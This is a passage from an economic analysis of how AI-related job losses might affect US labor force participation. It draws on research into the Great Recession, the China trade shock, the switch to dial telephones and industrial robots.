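Cajner and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied how labor force participation in each state responded to downturns, which they measured by the fall in the state's output. To isolate the part of the fall that came from outside the state, they used the state's mix of industries five years earlier and the growth of those industries in the rest of the country. They also adjusted for age and sex, and estimated the effect for each later year separately so that the method did not force the effect to fade.

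| Response to a fall in output of 1 percent | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the same year | up 0.25 points | down less than 0.1 points |
| Largest effect | up 0.4 points, after 1 year | down 0.2 points, after 4 years |
| Back to the earlier level | after about 6 years | after about 8 years |

In the Great Recession, national output fell 8.1 percent below its trend. At 0.2 points of participation per percent of lost output, that implies a fall in participation of about 1.6 points. The age-adjusted national rate followed the predicted path closely, falling until about 2014 and then rising. By 2019 only a small part of the gap remained unexplained. Much of the rest of the three-point fall in participation came from aging.

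This also explains why so many people misread the data in 2014. In the simple equation, a single shock has its largest effect immediately and then fades. The actual effect kept growing for four years, so anyone who looked partway through saw unemployment recovering while participation got worse, the same pattern a permanent fall would have produced.

The delay came from people who had gone back to school, taken on the care of a home or family, or become ill or disabled, and who were slow to return to the labor force. People who said they wanted a job but had stopped looking did not cause it, since their number returned to normal at about the same time as unemployment. Illness and disability grew from the second year and outweighed family care in years five to seven, mostly among people aged 55 and over. Retirement if anything declined, perhaps because people postponed it when their savings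 lost value. An AI shock that came with rising share prices might not discourage retirement in the same way.

This method compares states with one another, so it would miss anything that lowered participation equally in all of them. The close match with the national figures for 2007–19 makes a large effect of this kind unlikely in that recession. But a wave of AI layoffs could reach every state within a year or two, and comparing states would then reveal little about its total effect.

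### Places that stay behind while the country recovers

Hershbein and Stuart (2023), in *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions*, found a less hopeful result for metropolitan areas. They studied the five American recessions from 1973 to 2009, counting 1980 and 1981–82 as one. Where a recession cut an area's employment by 10 percent more than elsewhere, employment was still about 11 percent lower seven to nine years after the recession ended. Some people left or never moved in, but too few to match the lost jobs, so the employment-to-population ratio was 3.4 percentage points lower. These gaps lasted until at least 2019.

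Earlier studies had found that local employment rates recovered completely within ten years. Hershbein and Stuart attribute the difference to short records, which tend to understate *r*. They simulated areas where a job loss permanently lowered the employment rate, then applied the earlier studies' model to the simulated data. The model wrongly showed a recovery, and the error would have been serious even with 100 years of data.

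Cajner and colleagues did not use that model in their main estimates, so the criticism does not refute their result. Migration may account for some of the disagreement, which remains unresolved. After a 1 percent fall in a state's output, they found that the number of residents aged 25 to 39 eventually fell by up to 4 percent. Because people of that age are likely to work, this alone lowered the state's participation rate by about 0.2 percentage points in the long run. Hershbein and Stuart estimate that such changes in who lives in an area explain only a minor part of the local losses.

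The two results can both be true, because Hershbein and Stuart measured gaps between places. Suppose 80 percent of working-age adults have jobs in each of two equal-sized cities. A recession lowers the share to 72 percent in one city and 78 percent in the other. Ten years later, the shares are 77 and 83 percent. The gap is still six points, but the average is back to 80 percent. Hershbein and Stuart stress that their findings are compatible with a national recovery.

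### Prime-age participation since 2015

The national recovery is clearest in prime-age participation. In their 2025 review for the Economic Policy Institute, Gould, Glynn and colleagues report that the rate fell from 83.0 percent in 2007 to 80.8 percent in 2015. At that pace, it would have been about 78 percent in 2024. Instead, it rose to 83.6 percent, 0.1 percentage points below its 2001 level and 0.6 points below its 1997 peak.

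By 2019 the rate had regained 1.7 of the 2.2 points lost since 2007. The pandemic pushed it back down to 81.4 percent in 2020, but by 2023 it was higher than before the pandemic. The rate recovered from the 2020 shock in about three years, but took well over a decade to recover from the 2007–09 recession. So even within the American economy, *r* varies with the kind of shock and with what follows it, such as the strong competition for workers among employers in 2021–23.

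*Better things come to those who wait* (Bivens et al., 2025) attributes the gloomy forecasts of the 2010s to the long tail of the Great Recession and concludes that economists cannot diagnose long-term causes of low participation while the job market is still weak. That advice is sound for the past decade, but if economists always waited for the job market to recover, they could not recognize a permanent fall in participation until many years after it happened. The fall in participation during 2026 is too recent to judge by this standard.

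### The long fall among men without degrees

Average participation has recovered, but with large differences between groups. Men's prime-age participation fell from 94.4 percent in 1979 to 89.3 percent in 2024, and among men without a four-year degree it fell 7.3 points.

| Prime-age participation | 1979 | 2001 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a degree | 93.6% | 89.4% | 85.4% | 86.3% |
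| Men with a degree | 97.0% | 95.7% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Women without a degree | 60.3% | 74.1% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Women with a degree | 73.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| Everyone | 77.9% | 83.7% | 80.9% | 83.6% |

Women's entry into paid work offset the decline in men's participation until about 2000. Since then, the participation rate has fallen 3.1 percentage points among both women and men without degrees. Only women with degrees participate at a higher rate than in 2001. The average recovered because their rate rose and because many more people, especially women, now have degrees.

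The figures imply that the share of prime-age women with a degree rose from about 29 percent in 2001 to 46 percent in 2024, and the share of men from about 30 to 38 percent. If those shares had stayed at their 2001 levels, the overall rate in 2024 would have been about 82 percent, nearly two points lower than in 2001. This probably exaggerates the loss, because many people who would once have stopped at high school now finish college, and those who remain without a degree are more likely than before to have poor health or other trouble finding work. Still, it is fair to doubt that the losses of the 2000s were simply reversed.

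Gould and colleagues reply that weak job markets caused much of the men's decline. They divide the years since 1979 into two kinds:

- In 1995–2000 and 2014–24, unemployment averaged 4.7 percent and men's participation rose by about 0.1 points a year.
- In the other 30 years, unemployment averaged 6.8 percent and men's participation fell by about 0.2 points a year.

Hamilton Project's *Labor Force Nonparticipation* (2019) likewise reports that researchers generally find weak demand for workers more important than people's willingness to work.

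It is hard to dispute that demand affects participation, but it is less clear how much of a decline a strong job market can reverse. Among men without degrees, strong job markets stopped the fall and reversed a little of it. Their participation rate barely moved in the boom of 1995–2000, from 89.8 to 89.9 percent. Between 2014 and 2024, they regained 0.9 of the 8.2 percentage points they had lost since 1979, about a ninth.

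This pattern of losses in bad years and little recovery in good ones could come from hysteresis, or equally from a steady fall in p* that good years temporarily mask. Several lasting changes could have caused such a fall. Manufacturing employed 28.5 percent of working men in 1979 and 12.8 percent in 2024. The armed forces shrank from the equivalent of 14 percent of prime-age men in 1967 to under 4 percent. Incarceration rates quadrupled in the 1980s and 1990s, and a prison record makes it harder to get a job. Gould and colleagues also cite an estimate by Valletta and Barlow that the loss of routine manual jobs explains 1.3 of the 2.3 points by which prime-age participation fell between 2000 and 2017. Participation then rose by 1.9 points in seven years, although factory work did not regain its share of jobs, so either the estimate was too high or other forces outweighed the loss.

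If the decline in men's participation is hysteresis, it must pass from one generation to the next. Everyone who was prime-age in the 1981–82 recession had left that age group by 2012, so lasting harm to those workers cannot be holding down the prime-age rate today. In *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men*, Binder and Bound (2019) describe one way the decline could be passed on. They argue that no list of separate causes explains it, and that poor job prospects and changes in family life reinforce each other. A man with poor prospects is less likely to marry and support children, and a man without a family to support has less reason to take a bad job. Fewer men then work, even after jobs return. Mei and Rindels found that people displaced when young were less likely to marry, which fits this account but does not show that staying single led them to work less.

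The men's history shows that the national participation rate can hide a large group's decline. Their participation fell for 35 years, but the national rate rose for most of the first two decades because women were entering the labor force. That increase could happen only once. If AI pushed a similar group out of work now, there might be no comparable group of new workers to offset the loss.

### Whether the same recovery would follow AI layoffs

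Participation recovered after the Great Recession only when employers were short of workers. Cajner and colleagues estimate that the flow of people from outside the labor force into jobs drops after a shock and surges only once unemployment has fully recovered. If AI layoffs kept unemployment high for ten years, that surge might not begin until after those ten years.

The people who leave the labor force in a recession are usually less educated, whereas AI may displace graduates in desk jobs. Cajner and colleagues found a large drop in participation among prime-age workers with less education and no significant change among those with more. Between 2007 and 2014, participation fell by 3.5 percentage points among men without degrees and 1.3 points among men with degrees, and did not fall among women with degrees. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to expect AI layoffs to cause fewer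 exits from the labor force than past recessions of the same size, because none of those recessions took away a large part of the work that graduates do.

AI layoffs might also keep coming. If a new shock lowers participation by *d* points every year, the rate in the simple equation settles where the yearly loss equals the yearly recovery:

- long-run participation = p* − d / (1 − r)

Suppose AI displaced an extra 1 percent of the workforce every year and 8 percent of those workers stopped looking for work. That would take about 0.05 points off participation each year. With *r* at 0.9, the rate would settle about 0.5 points below p*. The earlier estimate for the same layoffs was 0.9 points because it assumed that nobody who left came back before 67. If 26 percent stopped looking, the rate would settle about 1.6 points below p*. In both cases, participation would recover once the layoffs stopped.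 With *r* at 1, it would keep falling for as long as the layoffs continued and would not recover afterward.

Recessions and automation also affect output differently. The shocks that Cajner and colleagues studied were falls in production, and firms needed people again as spending recovered. With AI, production could rise while firms cut staff, so an estimate based on lost output cannot predict the effect on participation. The low unemployment of 2014–24 drew people back into the labor force because firms had few other ways to expand. How far that would happen again depends on how much of the added work firms could give to AI systems.

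## People, places and generations: the China trade shock

The surge of Chinese imports after 1990 is a closer parallel to AI than a recession is. After a recession, employers want many of the same workers back, but the American factories that closed because China could make furniture or toys more cheaply mostly stayed closed. Chinese products rose from 0.6 percent of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007, with the fastest growth after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Over about the same period, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent.

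Chinese imports hit some towns hard and barely touched others, so economists can compare them, and can follow the towns and their workers for almost two decades. Many economists had expected the losses to spread thinly across the country, because a laid-off furniture worker in North Carolina could change industry or move to another state. Autor, Dorn and Hanson wrote in *The China shock* that the episode challenged much of what economists believed about how labor markets adjust.

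### How economists isolated China's effect

The main studies divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, gave each zone a share of the growth in Chinese imports according to what its factories made:

- exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the area's share of the industry's national employment × growth in imports from China in that industry) / the number of workers in the area

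Suppose that 5 percent of the country's furniture workers live in an area with 100,000 workers, and that furniture imports from China grow by $10 billion. The area's share of that growth is $500 million, so its exposure is $5,000 per worker. An area that makes machine tools, which China hardly sold to the United States, would have almost no exposure even if just as many of its people worked in factories. The size of the manufacturing sector explains only about a quarter of the differences in exposure between areas. Most of the rest comes from what *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) describes as differences in initial specialization.

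Imports can also grow because Americans want more of a product. In a housing boom, furniture imports and American furniture jobs might rise together, which would hide the damage from Chinese competition. The economists therefore used China's sales to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland) to predict each industry's import growth. If Chinese toy sales surge in all eight at once, the most likely cause is a change in China.

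This method would fail if demand shifted in the same way in every rich country, or if the industries facing Chinese competition were already in unusual decline. Later studies checked for earlier declines and in most cases found none. Exposure to Chinese imports was also barely correlated with exposure to the automation of routine work, so the spread of computers probably does not explain the results.

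### Lost factory jobs and falling participation

Between 1990 and 2007, areas more exposed to Chinese imports lost factory jobs and did not gain other jobs to replace them. The table shows the effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over ten years, in percentage points of the population aged 16 to 64. The average area's exposure rose by about $1,900 per worker per decade.

| | Everyone | Some college or more | No college |
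|---|---|---|---|
| Working in manufacturing | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| Working elsewhere | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.53 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Out of the labor force | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

The employment rate fell by 0.77 percentage points, and higher nonparticipation accounted for about 71 percent of the drop. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share was 84 percent. People with no college education also lost jobs outside manufacturing, possibly because shops, builders and truckers had fewer local customers. The number of working-age residents hardly changed, so few people seem to have moved away.

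About one person went onto federal disability insurance for every ten who lost employment. Disability payments rose by $8.40 per resident for each $1,000 of exposure, while payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports, rose by 23 cents.

The 71 percent is far above the 15.7 percent of long-tenured displaced workers who were outside the labor force in January 2026, but that survey follows only displaced workers, while the trade study counts everyone in an area. A displaced furniture worker might take a supermarket job that would otherwise have gone to a neighbor, who then gives up looking. The survey records the furniture worker as reemployed, but the area has one fewer person working and one fewer in the labor force. When the total number of jobs falls, surveys of displaced workers can therefore understate the loss of participation.

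In *Trade Adjustment* (2014), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song used Social Security records to follow individual workers from 1992 to 2007. They compared people whose 1991 industries later faced heavy Chinese competition with similar people in other industries. Over those 16 years, workers from heavily exposed industries earned less in total than those from lightly exposed ones, by a little under half a year's pay, and were more likely to end up on disability benefits.

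Low-paid workers lost the most. They often moved to another manufacturing industry, where they again faced competition from Chinese imports. Better-paid workers more often left manufacturing and lost little. Similar studies in Finland, Germany and Britain also found slower earnings growth among workers in exposed industries.

### After the imports leveled off

China's share of American manufacturing imports barely changed between 2010 (23.4 percent) and 2018 (23.6 percent). If displaced workers had only needed time to retrain or move, the areas exposed to Chinese imports should have caught up during those years.

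In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) estimated that Chinese competition since 2000 had lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 points by 2019, more than half of the actual decline. Gains in other jobs offset only about 14 percent of this loss, and the rest was a fall in overall employment. The population fell modestly, and only among immigrants and among American-born people aged 25 to 39. The damage was worst in areas that had few graduates or depended on a few industries.

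Employment rates in coal regions were also still low more than 25 years after the industry's decline began in 1980. Neither case is hysteresis in the strict sense, because the causes never went away. Imports stayed at their new level, and mining jobs did not come back.

### New jobs for different people

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) follows workers as well as areas. It uses employers' unemployment insurance filings, which the Census Bureau can link to each worker's age, sex, education and country of birth. The study covers people aged 18 to 64 in 43 states from 2000 to 2019.

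By 2019, compared with an area of average exposure, an area one standard deviation more exposed had lost factory jobs equal to 1.4 percent of its working-age population in 2000. Its other jobs had grown by 3.5 percent of that population, for a net gain of 2.1 percent. All of this net gain came after 2010.

But the employment rate was still about a point lower, because the number of working-age adults had also grown, by 3 to 5 percent depending on the method. In 2000, about 74.6 of every 100 working-age adults had a job. Adding 2.1 jobs makes 76.7. If the number of adults grew by 4 percent, that is 76.7 jobs among 104 adults, an employment rate of 73.8 percent.

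The one-point gap in 2019 is not statistically significant, although the 1.4-point gap in 2010 was. The study also finds population growth in exposed areas where the 2021 study found a modest decline. The two used different records and adjusted for different features of the areas, so the size of any remaining gap in employment rates is uncertain. The finding about who took the new jobs rests on much larger differences:

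| Source of the extra jobs held in 2019 | Percent of the area's working-age population in 2000 |
|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 who had since started work | +1.68 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 | +1.04 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other areas | +0.29 |
| Fewer workers arriving from jobs in other areas | −0.58 |
| People employed in 2000 with no recorded job in 2019 | −0.42 |
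| Workers passing the age of 64 (the remainder) | +0.10 |
| Total | +2.11 |

Most of the extra jobs went to young people and to adults taking their first recorded American job, many of them immigrants. Women took almost three-quarters of the extra jobs, and college graduates took more than nine-tenths. Employment fell among American-born white and Black people without degrees, and rose among American-born Hispanic people and Asian immigrants.

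Autor and colleagues found that the extra adult women in work were all immigrants. The gain therefore isn't explained by the added-worker effect, in which women take jobs because their husbands have lost factory work.

More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. About 62 percent of the net gain was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of the national earnings distribution for 2000, and 6 percent was in the top third. Autor and colleagues suggest that part of the demand came from former factory workers who stayed in the area as they aged. Their Social Security and Medicare brought in money from the rest of the country, which paid for clinics and nursing homes. The younger people who came to staff them had children who needed teachers.

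More than half of the loss of factory jobs came from young people not taking the factory jobs that earlier generations had taken, and only about a seventh came from workers moving to other local sectors. The number of young white and Black Americans starting any kind of work in exposed areas also fell. The records include people's location only while they have a job, so researchers cannot tell from them whether these young people moved away, went to college or stayed at home without work. The national participation rate would fall only if they stayed out of the labor force.

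### A town that recovers without its workers

A town's employment rate can recover fully even if nobody who lost a job ever works again. Suppose 750 of a town's 1,000 adults aged 18 to 64 work, 100 of them at a furniture factory. If the factory closes and none of the 100 finds another job, the employment rate drops from 75 to 65 percent.

Over the next twenty years, 400 of the adults pass 64, and 400 young people and newcomers take their place:

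| | Adults | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Former furniture workers still under 65 | 40 | 0 |
| Other original residents still under 65 | 560 | 400 |
| Young people and newcomers | 400 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 |

The employment rate is back at 75 percent. The newcomers hold 250 jobs that older residents retired from and 100 new jobs at a hospital. Of the 100 furniture workers, 60 are now too old to count toward the rate and 40 are still out of work.

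The town's employment rate recovered although none of the furniture workers did, so a researcher who looked only at the rate would miss their losses. The rate recovered because the new residents were more likely to work than the people they replaced, perhaps because many moved there to take a job. If they had left jobs in other towns, their move would not have raised the national rate. The national loss from the closure would then shrink only as the furniture workers reached retirement age.

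### What became of the factory workers

The real factory workers did better than those in the example. Autor and colleagues followed people who had manufacturing jobs in 2000. By 2010, those in a more exposed area were about 1 percentage point less likely to be working than those in an average area. By 2019 most of this gap had closed:

- They were 1.19 points less likely to be in a factory job in the same area.
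- They were 1.63 points less likely to have a job in another area.
- They were 2.49 points more likely to have a job outside manufacturing in the same area.

Together these leave them about 0.3 percentage points less likely to be working. The study describes "permanent falls in employment" among these workers, but its 2019 figures support only a small fall for the group as a whole.

Outcomes varied widely around the average. Workers who started in the bottom or middle third of earners lost more employment and were much less likely to move up to well-paid jobs. Those in the top third nearly caught up. Many people who had worked in high-paying industries ended up in low-paying ones, so their participation recovered more than their pay.

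The recovery is also partly a result of workers aging out of the study, which drops people each year once they pass 64. Everyone older than 45 in 2000, probably about a third of the original group, had been dropped by 2019. Older workers are the most likely to stop working for good after a job loss, so some of the gap may have closed because people who never went back to work were no longer counted.

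Fewer people than usual left exposed areas to work elsewhere, perhaps because they relied on nearby family, could not afford to move, or found that the places they might have gone were losing jobs too. Economic models of trade often assume that more people will leave when local jobs disappear.

### Local losses and the national total

These studies compare areas, so they cannot measure what happened to the whole country. Suppose Chinese imports lower the employment rate by three points in a furniture town and raise it by one point in a port city that handles the goods. The comparison shows a four-point loss, but the average loss is one point if the two places are the same size.

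*You Autor Know*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that people have widely misread the research as measuring the overall effect. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the 2021 study, also distinguished how much of the national decline in manufacturing was due to China from what happened to the worst-hit communities.

The objection is right, and it matters for participation. If 71 percent of the lost employment in the 2021 estimates became nonparticipation, Chinese competition would have lowered participation among working-age people by about 0.9 points (1.54 × 0.86 × 0.71). But this estimate assumes that areas with no exposure were unaffected. The prime-age participation rate in 2024 was only 0.1 points below its 2001 level, so if the national loss was that large, other changes offset almost all of it.

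Other research found offsetting jobs that the early studies had missed. Bloom and colleagues (2024), cited in Autor and colleagues' *Places versus people*, found that about 40 percent of the shift of jobs from manufacturing to other sectors took place within firms. These firms cut factory jobs in some places and added service jobs, often in others. Areas with many graduates gained a good number of the service jobs, while much of the industrial Midwest and South gained few. Few factory workers in exposed areas moved to another sector or region, so the firms seem to have filled the new jobs mostly with other people.

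Germany's imports from China also grew quickly, but so did its exports of cars and machine tools to China. Regions that made these products gained jobs, while those that competed with Chinese imports lost them. In Japan, areas whose industries faced large growth in Chinese imports gained jobs, because many of the imports were parts that Japanese firms used in their own products. A study of French firms likewise found that imports reduced employment when they competed with what a firm sold, but not when they resembled the inputs it bought.

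Brazil's trade shock came from cutting its own tariffs in the early 1990s. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that the regions with the deepest cuts fell further behind over time, and that the effect on formal-sector earnings was about three times as large after twenty years as after ten. Many people who lost formal jobs went through a period without work and then took informal jobs, which lack legal protections and social insurance. Labor force surveys count informal workers as employed, so a country can regain its participation rate while many of its people have worse jobs than before.

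### How close the parallel with AI is

Autor, Dorn and Hanson presume in *On the persistence of the China shock* (Brookings, 2021) that job loss is "equally scarring" whether trade or technology causes it. Mei and Rindels's results suggest that job loss from technology may be worse, since workers displaced from occupations that technology was shrinking lost more than other displaced workers.

The trade losses fell mostly on manufacturing areas in the Southeast and Midwest, outside the big cities. Office work is more spread out, so AI layoffs might leave fewer towns without their main employer. But the recovery in exposed areas relied on the rest of the country, which sent them workers and paid for much of their health care. A shock that hit every area at once would leave fewer of them able to help the others.

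The effect differed most by education. For each $1,000 of imports, the employment rate fell by 1.11 points among people who had not been to college and by 0.42 points among those who had. Graduates in exposed areas later took most of the new jobs. A surge of imports from Japan between 1975 and 1985 mainly hit areas with higher incomes and more graduates. Eriksson and colleagues, as described by Autor and colleagues, found that it did not lower employment rates there.

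Graduates adjusted well to the China shock, which is encouraging for the places where AI would displace the most people, since they tend to have many graduates. But this may be a poor guide to AI, because graduates adjusted well when employers in growing industries wanted their skills, and AI can now do part of the work in those industries too.

The lesson about age is more likely to carry over to AI. Older workers hurt by trade mostly left the labor force and were unlikely to move or switch fields. Manufacturing also shrank largely because young people stopped entering it. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, an occupation could shrink for years with few layoffs, and surveys of displaced workers would record almost none of the decline.

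The trade shock was also slower than some forecasts for AI. It eliminated jobs equal to 1.54 percent of the working-age population, or about 2 percent of all jobs, over almost twenty years. In the slow path of Levy Yeyati's model, AI displaces 2.6 percent of the workforce in the peak year alone. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the trade estimate is a net loss, while the model's figure includes everyone displaced, even people who soon find other work. Still, the areas exposed to the trade shock took more than a decade to regain their lost jobs, after a much smaller shock than the one in the model.

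The fall in participation would depend on whether other sectors kept hiring. If AI eliminated 6.5 percent of jobs, no others appeared, and nonparticipation accounted for 71 percent of the loss, as it did in exposed areas before 2007, the national rate would fall by 0.065 × 0.71 × 61.8 = 2.9 points. That is about nine times the 0.3 points implied by an 8 percent exit share. New jobs would reduce the loss. After the trade shock, most new jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. Much of that work involves lifting patients, minding children or serving food, which AI cannot yet do cheaply. A displaced accountant could do some of these jobs, but many pay far less than accounting, and nursing and teaching would require new qualifications.

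## Workers displaced by earlier machines

Machines have replaced workers many times, and in a few cases economists have traced what happened to those workers and to the young people who would otherwise have gone into the same jobs. These cases are closer to AI than recessions and import competition are, because in those a machine doesn't take over the work.

### The switch to dial telephones

In 1920, most Americans made local calls by telling an operator whom they wanted to reach. The operator connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its workers were operators. Most operators were white, American-born women aged 25 or under.

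Connecting calls by hand became harder to manage as the telephone network grew. A network of 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and a network of 10,000 has about 50 million. AT&T therefore began to install mechanical switches. Each turn of the caller's dial sent an electrical pulse that moved the switches until they reached the right line.

AT&T's local companies converted to dial service one city or exchange at a time. Preparation took two or three years, but the change itself took a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dates these changes from company records and local newspapers, then compares 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that switched before 1940 with about 2,600 that did not.

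AT&T probably did not bias the comparison by choosing cities where women could easily find other work. The company converted mainly the larger cities, where manual switching was becoming unworkable, and the study compares cities of similar size. Before the switch, young women's employment had followed similar trends in the converted cities and the cities they are compared with.

After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working there as telephone operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. AT&T still needed people for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, but it preferred experienced operators for that work.

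### What became of the operators

Women are hard to follow through old census records because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had built online to link about 27,000 operators to their census records ten years later. They compared the operators with working women of similar age, race and marital status in the same neighborhood, and checked whether the gap differed between cities that had switched and those that had not.

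| Age when first observed | Still an operator ten years later, if service stayed manual | Fall in that share after the switch | Fall in the share still working at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | about 17% | 5 points | 3 to 4 points |
| 21 to 25 | about 25% | 7 to 8 points | about 3 points |
| 26 and over | about 40% | 12 to 14 points | about 7 points |

Older operators lost the most because they were the most likely to have made a career of the job. The estimates of lost work for the two younger groups are imprecise and may partly reflect chance.

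The last column roughly measures participation. The study counts a woman as working if the census recorded her as in the labor force with an occupation, so a woman looking for work could still count. By this measure, more than half of the women aged 26 and over who lost operator jobs they would otherwise still have held ten years later had left the labor force. That share is far above the 15.7 percent in the January 2026 survey of displaced workers.

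Some of the difference comes from the period. Many employers in the 1920s and 1930s refused to hire married women, and few people expected a woman to work all her life. Only 41 percent of the women in the sample, including the neighbors who had never been operators, were still working a decade later. It was socially acceptable for a displaced operator with a husband's income to leave the labor force, as it is today for a displaced worker near retirement age.

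Women telephone operators who kept working were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and their new occupations typically paid about 5 percent less. The older ones were also more likely to have moved away. A government survey from the time, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that 51 of 78 displaced operators (65 percent) were working a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and other employers had hired 33.

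### The young women who came after them

The switch also closed a common route into work. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so AT&T was always hiring, and as many as 15 percent of white women born in the United States around 1900 may have been operators at some point. If other jobs had not replaced these, participation could have fallen for a generation in the cities that switched.

It did not. About 40 percent of white American-born women aged 16 to 25 were in the labor force in these cities, and the switch changed that share by an estimated 0.03 points. The share who were in school or married did not change measurably either. Among those who worked, other jobs grew by about as much as telephone work shrank:

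| Job | Change in share of young women's jobs |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 points |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlor worker | +0.12 |
| Sales clerk | +0.08 |
| Office machine operator | +0.05 |
| Other office clerk | −0.26 |
| All other jobs (the remainder) | +0.19 |

Women in their early twenties more often took secretarial jobs, which paid about as well as telephone work, while teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less. The number of telephone jobs lost equaled 0.66 percent of the number of young women in these cities, and the data cannot quite rule out a fall in participation of that size at the usual significance level.

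Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for the new jobs. Young white women did not push other groups out of these occupations, and wages in them did not detectably fall, although the wage data are too rough to rule out a change of 10 percent either way. Cheaper telephone service cannot have created the jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after the switch. The best-supported explanation is that employers found new uses for workers whom AT&T no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had never employed secretaries, where a doctor, for example, could now hire a stenographer for the first time.

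This did not happen everywhere. Young women's employment fell after the switch in the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Great Depression. Cities dominated by manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also absorbed fewer young women.

Nationally, telephone companies employed about 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The number who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Most of the decline came from fewer young women entering the job than in earlier cohorts. The Depression probably contributed, since companies were hiring less anyway.

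The switch to dial telephones is the clearest known case of automation doing lasting harm to workers without permanently lowering labor force participation. Some operators left the labor force, but the young women who came after them were as likely to work as young women had been before, so the drop in participation would have faded as the operators grew old.

### Occupations that shrank over decades

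Few occupations disappear as suddenly as local telephone operation did. Since the 1980s, the United States has lost a large share of its routine jobs, such as factory assembly and clerical work, in which people follow set procedures that a machine can also follow. *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) finds that this happened mainly because fewer people entered these jobs, while the rate at which people left them did not rise. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014), which tracks moves into and out of work, finds that changes in the behavior of young people mattered most.

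Some of the people who would once have held routine jobs now do not work. *Disappearing routine jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2017) traced most of the decline in these jobs to a few demographic groups, which also accounted for a substantial share of the growth in the number of people without jobs and in low-paid manual work such as cleaning and serving food. The groups were mainly men with little education and women with an intermediate level, according to Cortes's *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*. Women in clerical work, who tended to be better educated, more often moved to better-paid occupations.

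These findings cannot show how much of the loss machines caused. When Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu added better automation technology to a model in which people choose whether to work and in what occupation, the technology explained only a small part of the changes. Import competition, weak job markets and changes in what people wanted from work may explain some of the rest.

Men who stayed in routine jobs as those occupations shrank also had much slower long-run wage growth than men who switched, even those who moved to low-skilled manual work.

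*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish records that follow the whole working population for decades. It compared workers whose occupations later shrank with similar workers whose occupations did not. Because people may avoid occupations they expect to decline, the economists used published forecasts to identify declines that workers could not have foreseen. Between 1986 and 2013, the average worker in a declining occupation lost no more than 2 to 5 percent of total earnings, or about 7 to 17 months' pay over the 28 years. Part of the loss came from fewer years in work and more time unemployed or retraining.

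Edin and colleagues found considerably larger losses among people who were initially near the bottom of their occupation's pay range. But the average loss is much smaller than the 1.4 to 2.8 years of earnings that Davis and von Wachter estimated for American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs. The two figures measure different things, because the Swedish one covers everyone who started in a declining occupation, including those who left for a better job or kept the old one until they retired. The Swedish result suggests that an occupation can shrink for decades while most of its workers escape serious harm.

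The Dutch evidence is similar. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses records of firms' spending on automation. Firms tend to make these investments in bursts, so the economists could compare workers at firms that had just made a large one with workers at firms that would do so later. Automation made workers more likely to leave their employer. Over the next five years, they lost wages equal to 9 percent of one year's earnings, about a month's pay, almost entirely because they worked fewer days. Older workers, middle-educated workers and those at smaller firms lost more. Investment in computers caused no such losses.

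*Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the paper by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, reports that unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of the lost pay, and that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do. But the study follows only workers at the firms that automated, so it would miss any layoffs at rivals that lost customers to those firms. *Robots and Non-Participation*, by Di Giacomo and Lerch, suggests that such layoffs happen. It reports that robots in Europe eliminated jobs mainly at firms that had not adopted them and could no longer compete.

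### Robots in American factories

An industrial robot is a machine that works without an operator and that people can reprogram for different physical tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. Between 1993 and 2007, American industry added about one robot for every thousand workers. Car makers used 38 percent of all robots and electronics firms 15 percent, so robots were concentrated in a few parts of the country.

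Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, measured each area's exposure to robots much as economists had measured exposure to Chinese imports. They based each industry's growth in robot use on data from several European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Exposed area compared with an unexposed one | Country as a whole |
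|---|---|---|
| Employment-to-population ratio | −0.39 points | −0.2 points |
| Wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
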